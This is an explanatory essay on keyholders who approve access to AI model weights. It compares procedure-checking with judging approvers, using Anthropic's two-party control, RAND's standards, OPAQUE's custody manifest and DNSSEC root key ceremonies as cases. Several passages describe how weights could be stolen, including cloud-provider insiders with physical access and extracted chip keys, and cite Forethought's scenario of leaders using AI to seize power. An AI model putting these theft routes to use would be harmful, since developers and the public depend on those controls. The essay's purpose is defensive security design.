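# Keyholders for AI model weights: checking the procedure or judging the request

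## What a weight keyholder does, and the two ways to define the job

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run or change the model without the developer's permission. A weight keyholder is a person or body whose approval, or share of a cryptographic key, the developer needs before anyone can open, copy or move the file. Some proposals would give a frontier developer several keyholders so that no one person, including the chief executive, could take or redirect the weights alone.

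A company that appoints keyholders still has to decide what their job is. When a request for the weights arrives, a keyholder could approve it after confirming that it went through the required steps, or could judge whether the request is proper and refuse it if it is not. The two jobs call for different people on different terms, and they differ most when the request comes from whoever runs the company.

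### Weights, keys and thresholds

Weights attract this much concern because nobody can recall a copy. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, separate weight theft from other harms by insiders because sabotage and misuse happen on the developer's own systems, whereas a copied model leaves the developer's control altogether. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many safeguards sit inside the weights or in layers closely tied to them, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The thief would also get for free a model that cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, although attackers had broken into other systems at leading AI companies.

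A developer can encrypt the weights so that the file is useless to anyone without the key, a long secret number. Whoever controls the key then controls the weights, and the developer can split the key among several people. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, five people each hold a share. Any three shares, the threshold number, are enough to rebuild the key, while two reveal nothing about it.

The standard way of doing this, Shamir's secret sharing, rests on school algebra. Take a curve of the form y = s + ax + bx², where s is the key and a and b are random. Each keyholder receives one point on the curve. Three points fix a curve of this kind exactly, so three keyholders can work out where it crosses the vertical axis and read off s. Two points leave every possible value of s open, because for each candidate key some curve passes through both points. (In practice the arithmetic runs on whole numbers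 modulo a large prime, which is what makes the secrecy exact.)

The threshold also determines how many keyholders it takes to block a request. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an executive who wants the weights has to persuade three people, and the company can lose two shares and still have access. But two refusals can't block a request, because the other three keyholders are enough to approve it. In general, blocking an m-of-n arrangement takes n − m + 1 refusals, which is three under 3-of-5, two under 4-of-5, and one under 5-of-5, where losing a single share would also lock everyone out permanently. A keyholder who doesn't respond has the same effect as one who refuses. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, so a requester who knows the keyholders can choose whom to ask first.

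Software can enforce a similar rule without splitting any key. The simplest case is two-party control, which Anthropic applies to its weights and which requires a second person to approve before the first gets access. *Multi-party Approval*, a guide from the cloud data company Snowflake, describes a product in which approvers vote to approve or reject a request, and a single rejection ends it. Administrators can't delete an approver who is part of an active policy, and changing an approver's password or email address also requires approval from several people. Without protections like these, an administrator could replace the approvers.

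A software rule works only as long as nobody can rewrite the software. Key-splitting does not depend on such a rule, but the machine that combines three shares holds the whole key and could keep it. One approval for one purpose can then become permanent access, unless special hardware holds the rebuilt key and never releases it.

### When an approval matters

Keyholders cannot approve every use of the weights. A model that serves the public answers users around the clock, so its servers keep a usable copy of the weights in memory. Three people could not sign off on each answer, and requiring them to would effectively shut the model down. Development is nearly as hard to control through approvals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that building a large model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to the weights. The first remedy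 it proposes is to limit access to people who need it, for only as long as they need it.

Approvals therefore make most sense for requests that would change who holds the weights or what the model will do. Copying is the clearest case, because it cannot be undone. Moving the weights to another site is nearly as clear, because the new site will have different staff and may have a different legal owner and weaker defences. Research that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on suggests that security even at existing AI data centres may not stop the most sophisticated attackers.

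It is harder to draw a rule for retraining a model or removing its safeguards, because these change the model without moving the file. Companies have legitimate uses for a "helpful-only" version, one without the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used such a version of its Claude Mythos Preview model in a trial measuring how far the model helps people with virology protocols. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, suggests that access to such versions could require permission from several people. The main difficulty, which the study also describes, is that any further training could in principle produce a model that breaks its original rules, and technical staff retrain models all the time during research. One partial answer in the study is to require more signatures as a project uses more computing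 power, but this leaves small retraining runs uncovered.

The remaining moment is when an outside party gets access. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that the non-profit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The institute wanted to test a model on a confidential biology dataset, and Anthropic wanted to keep its weights private. OpenMined put the weights and the dataset into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read, and each side could approve or deny every computation in the test. Once both were in place, the evaluation took under two hours. This was a single planned exercise between willing partners, but it shows that approval from two organisations with separate interests need not take long.

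The one gap left in this list is unmonitored use. An executive who wants to use a powerful model privately doesn't need to copy anything, only an account on the ordinary servers with the monitoring turned off. To guard against that, keyholders would have to approve changes to who may use the model unmonitored, as well as movements of the file.

### Two definitions of the role

Three questions separate the jobs.

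| | Procedure-checking keyholder | Judging keyholder |
|---|---|---|
| What must the keyholder check? | That the required steps took place: the right people signed, the signatures are genuine, any waiting period has run out | The same steps, and also whether the request is legitimate: what it is for and who will control the weights afterwards |
| On what grounds may they refuse? | A missing or defective step, and nothing else | Also an improper or unexplained purpose, even when the paperwork is complete |
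| What are they answerable for afterwards? | Approving a defective request, or holding up a complete one | Whether the decision was a sound one, in either direction |

Suppose a chief executive asks for a copy of the weights at a new data centre and attaches a sign-off from the security team and a signature from the chair of the board. A procedure-checking keyholder verifies both. They may also compare the file with a fingerprint taken after training, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. If everything matches, they must approve. Lawyers call this kind of duty ministerial, meaning that the person has to act when defined conditions hold and has no discretion. If the copy later does harm, the keyholder still did the job correctly, and the blame lies with whoever signed earlier or wrote the procedure.

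A judging keyholder does all of that and also asks who runs the new data centre, why the existing sites will not do, and whether the chair understood the request before signing it. This requires information, expertise, time and legal protection that a checker can mostly do without. A judging keyholder can also wrongly refuse something the company had every right and good reason to do, a mistake a checker cannot make.

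A keyholder in the narrow role stops a lone employee, a forged request, or an intruder with one stolen password, but cannot make up for judgment that nobody exercised earlier. By confirming that the required approval exists, the keyholder protects the decision of whoever the procedure names, whether that is an independent board or only the chief executive.

Rubber-stamping is approval without examination by someone whose duty was to examine. A keyholder whom a company has deliberately assigned only to check the procedure is not rubber-stamping. A checker who passes two hundred complete requests in a row leaves much the same record as a judge who passes two hundred unread, but only the checker has done the assigned job. The judge's failure does more damage, because a board or regulator who believes that someone has weighed a request has less reason to weigh it again. A company can also test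 a checker fairly easily, by sending a request with a forged signature and seeing whether it is rejected. Testing a judge is harder, because people may disagree about the right answer. Engineers at Google, in their guidance on review culture, want staff to think ahead of time about their role in approving changes, and keyholders have to start by knowing which of the two roles they hold.

### When the request comes from the top

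Ordinary security assumes that management is one of the defenders. Forethought, a research organisation, has made the fullest argument for extending keyholders' control to management itself. It starts from the claim that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, many of whom could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead, so a person with sole control of such systems would face fewer people able to refuse.

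As models become more dangerous, companies will restrict access to them but may well exempt the person at the top, who could then end up with sole control. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, arguing that it raises their productivity or reduces the company's legal liability, and a head of state could invoke national security. Forethought expects that employees would find this hard to stop even if they wanted to. Automation makes the problem worse, because researchers who no longer build the models no longer need access to them. Security therefore has to hold against the most senior insiders. Possible measures include requiring permission from several people, routing all use through a system that logs it, and never training a version without safeguards.

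This is an argument from incentives, illustrated with invented scenarios rather than cases of executives who have tried such a thing. It depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields like cyber offence and military research. One of its premises already has some support. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and then, in April 2026, gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners because of its hacking abilities. During that period the company's own staff had a capability that the public did not.

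One objection is that a leader powerful enough to misuse the weights could also abolish the keyholders. Forethought accepts that this could happen. It replies that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, which is a guess about character, and that a safeguard is harder to remove once it is established, well justified and easy to live with.

 The second half has a practical consequence for keyholders: dismissing or replacing one of them has to need the others' approval too.

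The two roles differ when a chief executive with the authority to ask submits a request with complete forms and genuine signatures. A keyholder who only checks procedure does nothing wrong by approving it. A keyholder who judges requests must also decide whether to grant it, often without help from the paperwork, because a request for a model version without safeguards looks the same whether it is for a safety evaluation or a private project. Forethought concedes that rules have trouble telling such requests apart.

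Major Harold Hering met the same problem in 1973, while training as a US Air Force launch officer for nuclear missiles. Only the president could order the launch of a Minuteman missile, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, and the crew's checks were procedural. Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), a radio documentary with Hering's own account, explains that two officers each decoded the order, compared the results and turned their keys together, so that neither could launch alone. Hering was satisfied with those checks, but he asked what check there was on the president, and how he could know that an order was lawful and came from a sane president. Ron Rosenbaum wrote in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) that the codes authenticate the order but nobody authenticates the person who gives it. The Air Force pulled Hering out of training about six days before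 graduation and told him that he had no need to know. He lost a promotion and his security clearance, and the Air Force retired him after some two years of appeals. General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, maintained that Hering had promised to turn his key only on conditions, such as his own view that the order was legal. Hering denied this, saying that he never asked to judge the order himself and wanted only to hear that somebody above him did.

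The Air Force had reasons for not wanting launch crews to judge whether an order was justified. Sonya McMullen, a former launch officer, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if an adversary doubts that the crews will respond, and the former defence secretary William Perry put the president's time to decide under missile attack at six or seven minutes. Neither reason applies strongly to model weights. A request to copy a model can usually wait a day, and no adversary has to believe that the keyholders will say yes. But if the weights need an emergency move because an intruder is already inside the network, keyholders may have only minutes to answer. An executive with bad intentions would also be most likely to use such an emergency as a pretext.

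## Second approvers inside AI companies today

Anthropic's report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, released in May 2025 alongside the model Claude Opus 4, describes the company's two-party control over weights. AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against people using a model to make chemical, biological or similar weapons, and against outsiders stealing its weights. Two-party control is one of more than 100 security measures the company added against theft, and it is a modest working version of a keyholder.

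Anthropic wrote in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) that large technology companies already widely required a second approver, to guard against both advanced attackers and dishonest insiders, and that even small AI companies could adopt the rule.

### How the two-party control works

An employee who needs the weights first authenticates with a physical security key, which an attacker with only a stolen password does not have. The employee then gives a justification. A second person has to authorise the request when it arrives, so nobody can collect approvals in advance. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

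The time limit can greatly reduce the number of accounts an attacker could use to reach the weights at any moment. Suppose that 200 people each need the weights for two hours a month. If they all had permanent access, an attacker could target any of the 200 accounts at any time. With expiring access, they hold a total of 400 hours of access in a month of about 720 hours, so on average fewer than one account has access at a time. Anthropic counts this among the benefits because its security staff have less to monitor.

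But the time limit can't undo a copy already made. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to cross a connection of one gigabit per second, and a single permission could easily last that long. Anthropic separately caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At ten megabits per second, the same file would take more than nine days, long enough for someone to notice the traffic. Anthropic called its caps preliminary in 2025. It hopes eventually to make them so tight that a thief who had broken into much of the rest of the network would still struggle to get the weights out undetected. Such a cap applies to anyone copying the file, including a chief executive, unless somebody changes the setting.

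### What the second person is supposed to check

Anthropic describes the second approval as peer review, which suggests that the approver judges the request. The company claims a narrower benefit for the step, that an attacker who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights. A colleague can provide that benefit simply by confirming, for example with a phone call, that the person named in the request made it. In its description, Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as a good justification, whether the requester may choose the approver, or on what grounds the approver may refuse.

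Anthropic's earlier accounts do not settle whether the second approver checks the procedure or judges the request. In 2023 the company wrote that staff should ask a co-worker for time-limited access and give a business reason. A plan dated October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still displays in the history of its safety policy, called for a hardware device, a justification and an employee's approval, with only the permissions needed for the job. The comparisons in the 2023 post support both readings. One is a vault that opens only when two people turn two keys, where the second person needs only to be present. The others are the review procedures of manufacturing, food, medical and financial companies. In a drug factory, for example, a quality reviewer reads the record of a batch and can stop its release.

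Suppose an engineer asks at three in the morning for four hours' access to fix a fault on a server. An approver can rule out a stolen account by phoning the engineer and recognising their voice. To catch an engineer who is lying, the approver would have to find out whether there is a fault, whether fixing it requires the weights, and whether it can wait until morning. Only someone who knows the systems could do that. A colleague from the same team might, but is also likely to trust the engineer and to need a similar favour soon.

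Even the narrow job protects the weights only if the approver does it. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of taking over an engineer's account, including the security key, and then a 1 per cent chance of also controlling an approver's account. If honest approvers reject all of the attacker's requests, the attacker reaches the weights in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. If they grant half of those requests because the justification seems plausible, the attacker succeeds in about 50. With no second approver, it would be 100. So software that requires a second approval contributes little unless the approver checks with the requester, which becomes harder to sustain as the number of requests grows.

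Anthropic also uses second reviewers for code changes. For the code repositories that contain weights and security systems, the company requires extra reviews on some changes, cryptographic signatures, and a named team responsible for the critical parts. These reviews also help protect the approval software itself. A code reviewer can read the whole change before it takes effect, but someone approving access to weights sees only a stated reason for something the requester has not yet done. Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine code reviews, mostly for less sensitive files. Access requests would be harder to hand to a model, because most of the evidence about a person's intentions is not in the request.

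### Which insiders the rule covers

Bad requests can come from a stolen account, or from an employee who is authorized to make them and plans to steal the weights. Anthropic left such employees outside its Level 3 standard. According to its policy history, on 14 May 2025 the company amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that sets out these safety levels. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a foreign government. The amended footnote excluded every "sophisticated" insider.

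The May 2025 report reprints the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders. A basic insider has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. Despite their names, the categories depend on access rather than skill, so a gifted hacker in the sales department without this access counts as basic.

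Under these definitions and the two-party rule, every request that reaches a second approver comes from a sophisticated insider or from an intruder using such a person's account, because other employees can't request access. Anthropic therefore promised no particular level of protection against the only people whose honesty a second approver would have to judge.

The rule still makes things harder for a dishonest engineer, who has to persuade a colleague to agree and then act before the permission expires. When Anthropic announced the protections, it also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats, but it claimed protection only against outsiders and low-access staff. A developer that wanted keyholders as a check on trusted employees, let alone on its own chief executive, could not rely on that claim.

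In November 2025, Oliver Habryka started a public argument about how many people the exclusion covers with a post on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, among others. Claude runs in data centres that belong to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft joined them on the day of the post, so copies of the weights are on those companies' machines. A senior executive at one of them could order a team to go in and have the access logs altered. Habryka argued that anyone with unlimited physical access to a computer can get at what is in its memory without too much difficulty. He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy, though he didn't think the choice was particularly reckless.

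Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its Level 3 protections everywhere it deploys its models and had made no exception for cloud providers. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May footnote dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the scenario was out of scope. He counted people at partner companies with authorised access as insiders, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic understood "insider" that way. He and the people he consulted had imagined 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, whereas Karnofsky's definition seemed to him to cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber those who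 did.

Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, while the footnote refers to access to systems that process them. He could not find out why it was worded that way. A data-centre technician may have physical access to a machine without permission to open the weights on it. If the exclusion covers only people with permission, the technician is among the attackers Anthropic promised to withstand. Karnofsky's impression was that the company met that standard, but he said that the decision was not his and that he did not know every detail. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its own staff can read customers' data. Habryka replied that current data-centre hardware does not withstand a determined team with physical access to it.

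Habryka seems to have been right that the footnote was unclear, and Karnofsky promised to push for better wording. They agreed more about the threat itself. Habryka estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. Karnofsky thought executives were unlikely to approve one, at least until AI was far more capable.

For anyone designing a keyholder scheme, the route Habryka described matters more than how likely it is. A thief inside a cloud company never submits a request, so no approver can refuse it. Second approvals protect only copies that nobody can open without going through the approval system.

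### Anthropic's policy in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). In the version in force from July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the company plans to maintain or improve its Level 3 protections for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. The plan refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls" without listing them there, and the company may change the specifics as long as the protection stays at least as strong.

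Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. They apply once a developer has a model that could replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on the most privileged technical staff and on employees "up to and including the company's CEO", so the recommendation covers the threat from leadership that Forethought described. But Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. A developer might also satisfy this one without appointing an approver, since Anthropic would accept some mix of separating systems, controls and monitoring.

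In its roadmap of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. As of October 2026, the roadmap's goals on insiders were mostly about monitoring them. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders.

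An analysis of the records could pick out an engineer who has made six reasonable requests to six different people, a pattern that a second approver, who sees one request at a time, is badly placed to notice. However, the alert may come only after the theft, and the person who reads it may work for the executive it concerns. According to its policy history, Anthropic expanded the channels through which staff can report breaches of the policy in February 2026, as part of rules that also cover retaliation. Those rules concern employees who report a breach, but an approver who turns down a senior colleague's request has not necessarily reported anything and may want protection for the refusal itself.

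The October 2026 update to the roadmap is also relevant to Habryka's complaint. Anthropic is building its own data centres and has added goals for their physical security. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments. As Anthropic moves into its own data centres, more of the people with physical access to the machines will answer to it, which gives the company more control over them but also more insiders.

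### What outside standards ask of an approver

Anthropic draws part of its security programme from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue's version of the two-person rule, dual authorization, requires two authorised people to approve a privileged command or other designated action before it can run. The organisation chooses which actions to designate. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and advises organisations to consider the risk of delay where safety depends on an immediate response. It does not specify the grounds on which the second person should approve or refuse, so a company could meet the control with someone who only checks the procedure or with someone who judges the request itself.

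RAND, a research institute, has adapted the same catalogue to model weights. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, contains 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack that RAND's researchers consider highly feasible. They designed the controls so that a developer could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. Security Level 3 is the middle of five levels that RAND proposed for protecting weights, and is different from Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3. RAND designed the framework to protect against organised cybercrime and insider threats.

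When an employee with genuine permission asks for the weights, confirming their identity does little to prevent theft, because the identity is real. A second approval still forces a thief to recruit or deceive a colleague, which deters some people even if the colleague examines nothing. Beyond that, it helps only to the extent that the approver looks into the purpose of the request. A developer that wants to guard against insider theft therefore needs at least some approvers who judge the request, or other controls, such as the cap on outgoing data, that do not depend on the requester's honesty.

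Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest on RAND's scale, is meant to hold off the most capable state agencies even when they make the theft a top priority. Anthropic cites RAND's assessment that the level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The first revision of an SL5 standard has nevertheless appeared. It concentrates on requirements that a developer has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and organisational capability, so that the level remains reachable by 2028 or 2029. Keyholders who judge requests arguably belong among these requirements. A company can configure approval software in days, but it needs much longer to find people who understand the requests and whom the chief executive can't easily dismiss.

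### A key that software releases

A company does not need a person as approver if the job is only to compare requests with fixed conditions. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the security company OPAQUE, automates this check for weights that leave the developer's own servers. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, AI companies face growing demand from customers who want to run valuable models on infrastructure they control. A contract can limit what these customers do with the weights, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it. Under the manifest, the developer sends the weights encrypted and signs a statement of the conditions for unlocking them.

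To get the decryption key, a program on the customer's machine first asks the key broker, the service that guards the key, for a challenge, which is a value that works only once. The machine's processor, and its graphics chip if the conditions require it, then produce an attestation, a signed statement of what is running on the hardware. The attestation ties together the challenge, a fingerprint of the program and a temporary key for this launch. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them, and that the statement is fresh, so that an attacker can't replay an old one. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can read it, and sends it. Otherwise, it withholds the key. The developer can also withdraw access later if the conditions change.

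The broker only checks procedure. It checks every request the same way, unaffected by fatigue or pressure from a superior, and has no information about why the customer wants the model. Someone at the developer makes the judgments earlier, when deciding which machines and programs to approve. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the standard's purpose as "WCM protects the model from the customer." An executive at the developer with the authority to sign new conditions could still have the weights unlocked on a machine of their choosing, and the broker would correctly release the key. A developer could close that gap by requiring several human keyholders to approve any change to the conditions, and those people would need to understand what they were signing.

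OPAQUE has released the standard only as a developer preview, and there is still little evidence that it works. The company reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the program together in one ordinary process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying test suite has 91 cases, all of which test the protocol's logic against synthetic certificates, and it skips the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Passing the suite shows that a developer's code follows the protocol's rules, but the developer still has to test the machine it plans to use.

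OPAQUE also acknowledges that a valid signature can't show whether it came from the authorised chip or from an attacker who had already extracted the chip's signing key. More testing won't remove this limit. An attacker with a stolen key could meet every condition on the list, and the broker would have no basis for refusing the request. Researchers have documented physical attacks that extract such keys from confidential computing chips, so the manifest doesn't fully answer Habryka's worry about people who can open the machine.

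## Outside keyholders who check only the procedure: the internet's root key and the Clipper chip

People outside a company can do by hand what OPAQUE's key broker does in software. Since 2010, unpaid volunteers from around the world have travelled to two guarded buildings in the United States to help unlock the key that anchors the internet's naming system. They confirm that the staff follow the published steps, but nobody asks them whether the key should be used. In 1994 the US government gave two of its own agencies a similar task, for keys that could unlock private phone calls. The volunteers' narrow role has lasted sixteen years, while the agencies' role drew heavy criticism and the scheme ended within a few years.

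### The root key and the people around it

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name, such as a website's, into the numerical address of a server. It offers little protection against forged answers, which attackers can use for phishing or to redirect email, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which the holder of a private key uses to sign the data. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the data and that nobody has altered it since.

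The signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the directory of endings such as .com and .jp. Verisign, a US company, maintains the root zone and signs its contents with keys that it changes every quarter. The root key signing key ("the root key" below) signs Verisign's keys. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, keep a copy of the root key's public half and start every check from it. Someone who stole the private half could sign false keys and use them to forge answers that pass every check.

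ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, looks after the root key through an affiliate whose staff work under the name IANA. They keep it in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tries to open them. The modules sit in safes at El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, IANA gathers a group of people at one of the sites to use the key, in an event it calls a ceremony. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists who must attend, which comes to about a dozen people. The main roles are these:

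| Role | Who fills it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | IANA staff | Carries out most of the steps in the script |
| Internal witness | IANA staff | Checks that the administrator follows the script, and records every deviation |
| Two safe controllers | IANA staff | Open the two safes, one holding the modules and the other the cards that activate them |
| At least three crypto officers | Outside volunteers | Bring the keys to the boxes that hold the cards, watch, and vouch for the ceremony |
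| Auditor | Outside firm | Examines whether the ceremony complied with the rules |
| Verisign representative | Verisign | Represents the company whose keys IANA is about to sign |

Each site has its own seven crypto officers. Each officer holds an ordinary metal key to a deposit box inside one of the safes. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), the box opens only with that key and a guard key, which the ceremony administrator holds. Each box contains a smart card, and a module needs three of the seven cards to sign anything. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). A secret PIN would add little, because the protection comes from having to bring the right people together with the right metal keys.

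The officers never take the cards home or handle the root key itself. If three officers conspired outside the building, they would have only their three metal keys, which can't sign anything. The staff have the modules and the guard key, but they can't open the boxes in the ordinary way without the officers.

Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, each keep a smart card at home or somewhere else safe in case of disaster. Any five of the cards can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups. Once a year the holders have to prove that they still have their cards. IANA's recovery plans start once two cards are lost, because all five remaining cards would then be needed.

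IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* rules out anyone from an organisation that helps manage the root zone, which means ICANN, its affiliate and Verisign. Candidates must pass a background check and serve without pay, though they can claim travel costs and a stipend. The criteria include integrity and sound judgment, and strong technical knowledge is not the main consideration. IANA chooses the volunteers itself. It can dismiss a crypto officer who doesn't attend at least one ceremony a year and require officers to retire after five years. A company that chose the people who judge its requests would be tempted to pick agreeable ones, but an agreeable crypto officer does less harm because many other people watch the same steps.

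### A ceremony from start to finish

Verisign starts the work a month or two before the ceremony by preparing a file called the key signing request, according to CircleID (2023). The file contains the public halves of the keys that Verisign wants IANA to sign. IANA publishes a script for the ceremony and a link to the live video.

On the day, the safe controllers open the safes, and the administrator and the officers unlock the deposit boxes together. The officers' cards go into the module one at a time. At least three officers must stay while the module is active, so the staff can't collect three approvals and continue without them. Before signing, IANA must authenticate Verisign's keys, either by tracing them back to the previous set or by having recognised Verisign representatives vouch for them. After the module signs, the staff shut it down and return everything to the safes in sealed,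 numbered bags. The process takes a few hours.

One of the volunteers describes the job in *Signing the root in public* (2025), a post on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. He checks that seals are intact, that serial numbers match, and that the staff follow every step. Participants document and countersign each action. At the end, the group reviews what could have gone better. After one ceremony, for instance, IANA added a plastic shield to stop anyone from inspecting the contacts of a memory card by eye.

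The volunteers then vouch to the wider internet community that the staff conducted the ceremony properly, a duty listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. They do not vouch for the contents of the root zone. IANA takes requests to change the zone, and Verisign signs the results with its own keys between ceremonies. If IANA gave a country's domain to the wrong party, the crypto officers could not refuse the change and might not know about it.

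The outside auditors also check compliance. IANA (2026) reported that the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions in the handling of the root key. This is good evidence that the staff follow the rules, but weaker evidence about the rules themselves, because the auditors check the staff against the rules IANA has adopted.

### Why checking is enough for the root key

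IANA's policy allows the private key to be used only to sign the root zone's set of public keys and to sign itself, which proves that IANA has it. No signature can be valid for more than 21 days, and normally none can expire more than 180 days ahead. Covering a quarter therefore takes at least five signatures, all of which staff can prepare at one ceremony. Because the list of permitted uses is so short, an officer doesn't have to ask why IANA wants to use the key, and any other use is wrong regardless of who requests it or why.

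IANA also announces each use of the key long in advance. In October 2026, its *Root KSK Ceremonies* listed dates and agendas up to April 2027, when staff plan to delete the old root key and generate a new one. Even someone who knew little about cryptography could spot an operation that wasn't on that list.

The result is also public. Anyone can download the root zone's keys and check their signatures, and millions of users' resolvers do something like this automatically. On 11 October 2026, the root key was replaced for only the second time in its history. IANA had generated the new key in April 2024 and first published it in January 2025, signed by the old one. The new key had to appear there for 30 days before resolvers that update automatically would trust it, so an attacker would have had to control the old key undetected for a month to make them accept a false one. ICANN reported before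 the change that more than 95 per cent of the resolvers sending it data had adopted the new key.

The change went to plan. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's 15 October announcement that the switch was complete and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, says its editors queried the root zone the next morning and found the new key's signature. They also found two complaints on user forums, one from the administrator of some older mail servers and one from the owner of a router that knew only the old key. Systems like these reject valid answers when their list of trusted keys is out of date, so the mistake causes an outage rather than a silent breach. ICANN plans to revoke the old key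 on 11 January 2027.

Public checking catches a bad signature that IANA publishes, but it would not catch one that somebody made in secret and used against a single victim, whose resolver would accept it while everyone else saw the normal version. Preventing that depends on the safes, the cards and the people in the room. This risk is one reason IANA requires the officers to stay while the module is active and treats any undetected use of the key as completely unacceptable.

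A stolen root key would be a disaster, but IANA could replace it, whereas a developer has no such remedy for stolen weights. IANA generated a replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it before use because it was changing its hardware. If the staff lose track of a card or device that carries a new key between sites, they have to treat that key as compromised and never use it.

### What happened in 2020

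On 11 February 2020, the day before a key-signing ceremony in El Segundo, IANA staff found during routine maintenance that they couldn't open one of the two safes. Schneier (2020) relayed in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* that a locking mechanism wouldn't retract. Some participants had already flown in. IANA told the volunteers about the fault and possible new dates, and stated that neither the contents of the safe nor the DNSSEC service was at risk (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). It also had the option of moving the ceremony to Culpeper.

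The repair began on Friday morning and took until Saturday afternoon. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, then announced that his team had opened the safe and was fitting a new lock. The ceremony was to begin at midnight UTC on 16 February, about three days late (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*).

Nothing on the internet depended on those three days. February's ceremony normally prepares signatures for the quarter that starts in April, so IANA had about six weeks to spare. This margin allows strict safeguards. If the keyholders or their equipment can't act, nothing gets signed, and this does no harm for some weeks. A weight keyholder scheme could use the same arrangement for planned moves of weights between data centres, but not for emergencies.

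The pandemic was harder to deal with because the volunteers couldn't travel. At the end of March, participants on a mailing list for DNS operators discussed IANA's contingency plans. The first option was to hold the April ceremony on time with volunteers from several countries (quoted in Eklund-Löwinder, 2020, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*). The last was to hold a ceremony under the disaster recovery procedure with only staff present (quoted in Kisteleki, 2020, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*). One participant asked how the staff would use the volunteers' keys without the volunteers there.

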